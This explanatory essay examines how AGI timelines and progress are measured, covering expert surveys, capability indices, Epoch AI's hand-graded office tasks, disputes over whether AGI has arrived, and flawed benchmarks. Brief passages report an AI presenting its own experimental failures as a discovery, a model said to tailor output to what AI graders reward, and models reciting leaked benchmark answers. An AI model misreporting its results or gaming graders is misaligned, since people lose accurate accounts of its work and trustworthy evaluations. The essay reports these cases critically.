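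Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine built on different principles would need. He expected researchers to find a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. So far they have mostly improved the existing approach, which favours Cotra's method. But his conclusion that AGI would probably arrive before 2050 has held up better than her median, though 2050 is still in the future.

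### Asking experts

Surveys don't require a theory of what makes AI difficult, but their results depend heavily on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked academics when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said "never" and 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked a similar question online, and most of his 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence within half a century.

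*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, published in full in 2011. The respondents estimated when AI would pass a Turing test (by passing as human in conversation), match a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and exceed human intelligence. They disagreed about the order of the first three. One thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than passing as human, because the machine wouldn't have to hide its superior abilities.

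AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the median estimates from conference attendees were a 10% chance of AI passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. People who attend a conference on building AGI are probably unusually optimistic about it, as AI Impacts points out.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to reach a wider group in 2012 and 2013. They got 170 replies from attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the most-cited AI researchers. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted replied.

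| Survey | Replies | What machines would have to do | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | (same survey) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
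| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | (same survey) | Every occupation | 2116 |

The gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be possible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. They also assigned the two questions at random, which means the gap comes from the questions rather than from who answered them.

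One likely reason is that people asked about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking of the hardest cases. "Every task" is more abstract and may make people think of typical tasks. Whatever the explanation, respondents can't have had a settled view of the difficulty if a change of wording moved their forecasts by a lifetime.

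Their forecasts also shifted over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, the year before GPT-3 appeared, the date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. According to AI Impacts, the date for "every task" then fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after it.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on the most recent large panel, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records were asked about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such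 a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. The experts' two figures together imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, whereas their median estimate had once been 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus uses a different definition, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups' dates.

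### How the predictions turned out

Some older predictions can now be scored:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | It took 39 years |
| Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a person can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI will be largely solved within a generation | Wrong |
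| Most people in a 1972 London poll: human-level AI is at least 50 years away | Right |
| Goertzel, 2007: AGI research will revive within 5 to 15 years | Right, near the end of the period |
| Goertzel, 2007: powerful AGI is quite possible by 2020, with enough funding | It didn't happen, but nor did the funding |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2016: AI will write good school essays by 2026 | About three years too late |
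| The same respondents: robots will fold laundry as well as shop staff by about 2022 | Too early |

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Simon and Minsky expected general intelligence far too soon, while many forecasts since 2016 have underestimated the speed of progress in language and mathematics. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to produce publishable theorems by around 2060. AI has already proved some theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, although the survey question also required AI to choose the theorems. The same respondents were too optimistic about physical tasks such as folding laundry.

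The record also makes optimists look worse than they were, because until AGI arrives, the only predictions that can have failed are those that were too early. A prediction of AGI within 20 years can be proved wrong after 20 years, but a prediction of AGI within 100 years can't be proved wrong for a century.

Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The survey measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

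Even so, people who do well on such questions may not be better at predicting when AGI will arrive. When Epoch AI scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### What a date says about difficulty

A date is also a poor measure of difficulty because it depends on how much effort people put in. If 100 researchers need 50 years to solve one problem and 10,000 researchers solve another in 5, the second problem took ten times as much work but 45 fewer years.

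Goertzel made the same allowance in 2007, when he said his own project might succeed in five years with enough money. He thought copying the brain would take until about 2040. Most of the people surveyed at the 2009 conference disagreed with him about funding. When Goertzel and colleagues asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion a year, their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and some feared that so much money would slow progress. Money has since bought much of the computing power behind language models, so the respondents seem to have misjudged the kind of difficulty they faced.

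Rapid growth in resources further weakens the link between dates and difficulty. Cotra's lowest and highest comparisons differ by a factor of ten trillion. Developers would cross that gap in about 23 years at the growth in effective compute she assumed, and in less than 13 at the later estimate of growth. At the later rate, someone could be wrong about the difficulty by a factor of a thousand and only about three years out on the date, if that growth continued. If it stopped, the same mistake could put them out by decades.

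## How is the remaining distance to general intelligence measured?

In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel concluded that AGI might be fairly easy to recognise once achieved, for example if a robot graduated from university, but that measures of partial progress towards it were much more controversial.

His theory of cognitive synergy suggests why. Suppose running a shop takes ten abilities, and a system has nine of them but can't remember anything from one day to the next. By a count of abilities it is 90% finished, but it would be almost useless as a shopkeeper because it would lose every order overnight. Once engineers added memory, the system would seem to improve suddenly.

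Progress can look just as uneven when no ability is missing. If a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole job right about 35% of the time, assuming that mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99% per step, it gets about 90% of jobs right. The same improvement is therefore 9 percentage points when measured by step and about 55 when measured by whole job.

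### What the main measures count

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems separately for breadth and skill. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. DeepMind's lowest skill level is equivalent to an unskilled person. The higher levels require a system to match the median skilled adult, then the top 10%, then the top 1%, and finally to beat everyone. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of general AI.

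Current models are hard to place on this scale. They have proved theorems that no expert had been able to prove, yet they make mistakes in office work that a competent new employee would avoid. To count as general, a system must reach a given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. DeepMind did not specify exactly which tasks.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues supplied such a list in October 2025. They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They then took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

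| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

Adding up the points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Multiplying them would give both models zero, because neither could store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90 points but lacked this ability would have a kind of amnesia, much like the shopkeeper.

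GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models would do better in several rows. Their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that they have improved at reasoning about new problems. The zero for storing memories will be harder to raise while developers freeze a model's parameters after training. A harness can keep notes for the model, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as hiding the gap.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Skilled people first do each task so that the testers know how long it takes. The testers then give the tasks to a model and fit a curve to its results, which is roughly:

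P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3 hours, so its horizon is four times as long when measured at 50% success as at 80%.

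The 3.1-hour figure from May 2026 is the length of software task that a model could complete 80% of the time, and developers have released several stronger models since. The length of task a model can handle also varies greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research work. In October its agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

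The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as a basket of more than 40. Merging helps because a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%, and because few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, chosen so that this formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

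expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch set its scale so that GPT-5 sits at 150. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead at 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 174 should score about 71% and a model at 150 about 18%.

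The index is good for tracking how fast models improve. But it has no maximum, and no point on its scale marks general intelligence, so it can't measure the remaining distance. The Legg–Hutter measure has a maximum, but nobody can compute it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch has also tested more directly whether AI could do the work of Epoch's own staff. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger test and ran it on six models in October and six in November.

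The October round that Mantell and Stewart describe had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand, using the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of those standards that the work meets. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% each.

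*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November results. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements but completed none of the tasks to the required standard. The percentage of requirements met doesn't measure how much of the work is done, because the requirements a model misses may be the hardest ones, and somebody has to find and fix every fault before Epoch can use the result. The *Remote Labor Index*, which covers paid freelance projects such as architecture and animation, counts only work that human judges consider at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*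 reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 15.8% on that measure, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

Hong repeatedly found the same faults in the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work wouldn't have solved the problem.

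Such a fault can spoil a whole project. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

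Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, noticed similar weaknesses in Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking it for original academic research. The model found a good question and a clever way to answer it, but the paper grew to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. When he asked for a website about a famous literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model could fix such problems in minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

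Epoch's score may slightly understate what models can do, because the staff removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Adding a task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to only about 68%. The understatement will grow if Epoch keeps removing tasks as models learn to do them.

### How models that tie on an index can differ

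Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index but 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own work. An index only measures the abilities its benchmarks test. Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers are easy to check, while Epoch's tasks also require taste and a sense of what the person asking really wants. Two models could match on all 40 benchmarks and still differ widely in these abilities.

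This fits what users say about the two models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which wouldn't have helped with Epoch's human graders. This is one commentator's impression, but it would explain why Astra does worse on Epoch's tasks than on the index.

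Other tests of professional work rank the models in the opposite order. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. These are OpenAI's figures, and Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it does badly at software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced models to matter less, and a different choice of fields could have changed which model led.

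Benchmark scores also depend on the harness. On ShellBench, which tests everyday tasks with tools such as email and calendars, the older GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

Chance may also explain part of the gap. If 11 tasks count equally, a model that scores zero on two of them and full marks on the rest will score about 18 percentage points lower than a model with full marks on all 11. Epoch's test is good evidence that neither model can yet replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence about which model is better at office work in general.

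### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", but neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

A week later, the AGI Society, which represents the research community that Goertzel helped to found, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that no test is generally accepted, and the older proposals measure very different things. They include the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. The employment test, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed, requires a machine to do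 the jobs people are paid to do, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Language models have probably passed the Turing test. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Yet few people would expect GPT-4.5 to be able to do most jobs or make coffee.

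Astra's own results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check.

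Some of the argument is only about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. R&D World reports that Huang had already said earlier in 2026 that AGI existed, but he meant an agent that could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

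| Person | What counts as AGI | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Doing an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, years ago |
| Huang, earlier in 2026 | Building an app briefly worth a billion dollars | Yes |
| Brockman | Doing almost any intellectual task on a computer | "70 to 80%" earlier in 2026, yes by September |
| Mollick | Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost, with Fable 5.2 |
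| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people, from less reading | No |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about every test result and still give different answers, so no experiment will settle their disagreement. Brockman and Mollick have similar definitions, so they disagree mainly about facts, and the evidence favours Mollick. A system that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer should be able to do most of Epoch's work, but GPT-6 Astra met only 65% of the requirements a month after Brockman spoke. Brockman said AGI would still be uneven, but he expected it to manage nearly every task at a basic level.

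The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, already had a more specific test when Huang spoke. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had agreed on ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI can now do some of these, including much of the work on proofs. But the list also includes writing, with little human help, a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, so people who accept the test could still disagree about whether a machine had passed it.

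In December 2025 Yann LeCun argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and people don't notice the problems they can't solve. For example, there are about 10^30 possible pictures made of 100 black or white points. An arbitrary rule for sorting them into two groups needs a separate yes-or-no answer for each picture, which is far more than a brain with roughly 10^14 connections could store. People can learn only the tiny share of such rules that have some pattern.

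Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun is right that no physical system can learn everything, and Goertzel agrees. They differ over whether "general" is a good name for a system with such limits.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

To resolve disagreements about facts, people need scores they can trust, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that leaked answers, faulty tests and efforts to raise scores have made the best-known benchmarks unreliable.

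Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which leading systems scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. The company's staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

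Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct program could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model could score higher only if it had learned what the faulty tests accept.

At its launch, leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a replacement that included private code, while similar models scored over 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this gap came from longer and harder tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much leaked answers had raised the older scores.

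Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 8 points above the versions' true level. Where a model does the judging, it can give an answer higher marks than the content deserves because the answer is long or has impressive-looking citations.

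Such faults seem to be common. In October, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks. It approved one, found three flawed, and couldn't judge the other four because they came with too little information.

Landgrebe and Smith expect new, secret tasks to confirm their prediction about material missing from the training data. The results so far are mixed. Models now do very well at the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, though practice on similar games may have helped them. Epoch ran a related test with *Slay the Spire*, a card-based strategy game that has been on sale for nearly a decade. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest level, and 35% at the hardest level of a sequel that came out this year. Top human players win about 85% and 95% respectively. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so Astra's higher win rate doesn't mean it plays the new game better, but its skill can't have come only from reading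 about the old one.

Models did much worse when they had to invent a research method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to match the gains from a recent training technique they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Together, these results suggest that models can handle unfamiliar situations where the feedback is clear, but are much weaker at open-ended research. This limit is narrower than the one Landgrebe and Smith predicted.

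Their criticism hardly applies to newly solved problems, because the answers can't have leaked and a computer-checked proof doesn't depend on a badly written test. Training a model to find more such proofs also produces something valuable in itself, unlike training it to score well on a benchmark. The recent results in mathematics are therefore much better evidence of ability than any leaderboard. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and those solutions are equally better evidence than a leaderboard.

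A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model fails. Mathematicians can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that works, but an accountant who gets only one set of accounts in a hundred right is useless. New theorems therefore don't prove that machines can be trusted with ordinary work. Hand-graded tests like Epoch's are the best evidence on whether they can, even though the tests are small and slow to run, and the graders could be accused of bias because they are judging whether a machine can take their jobs.
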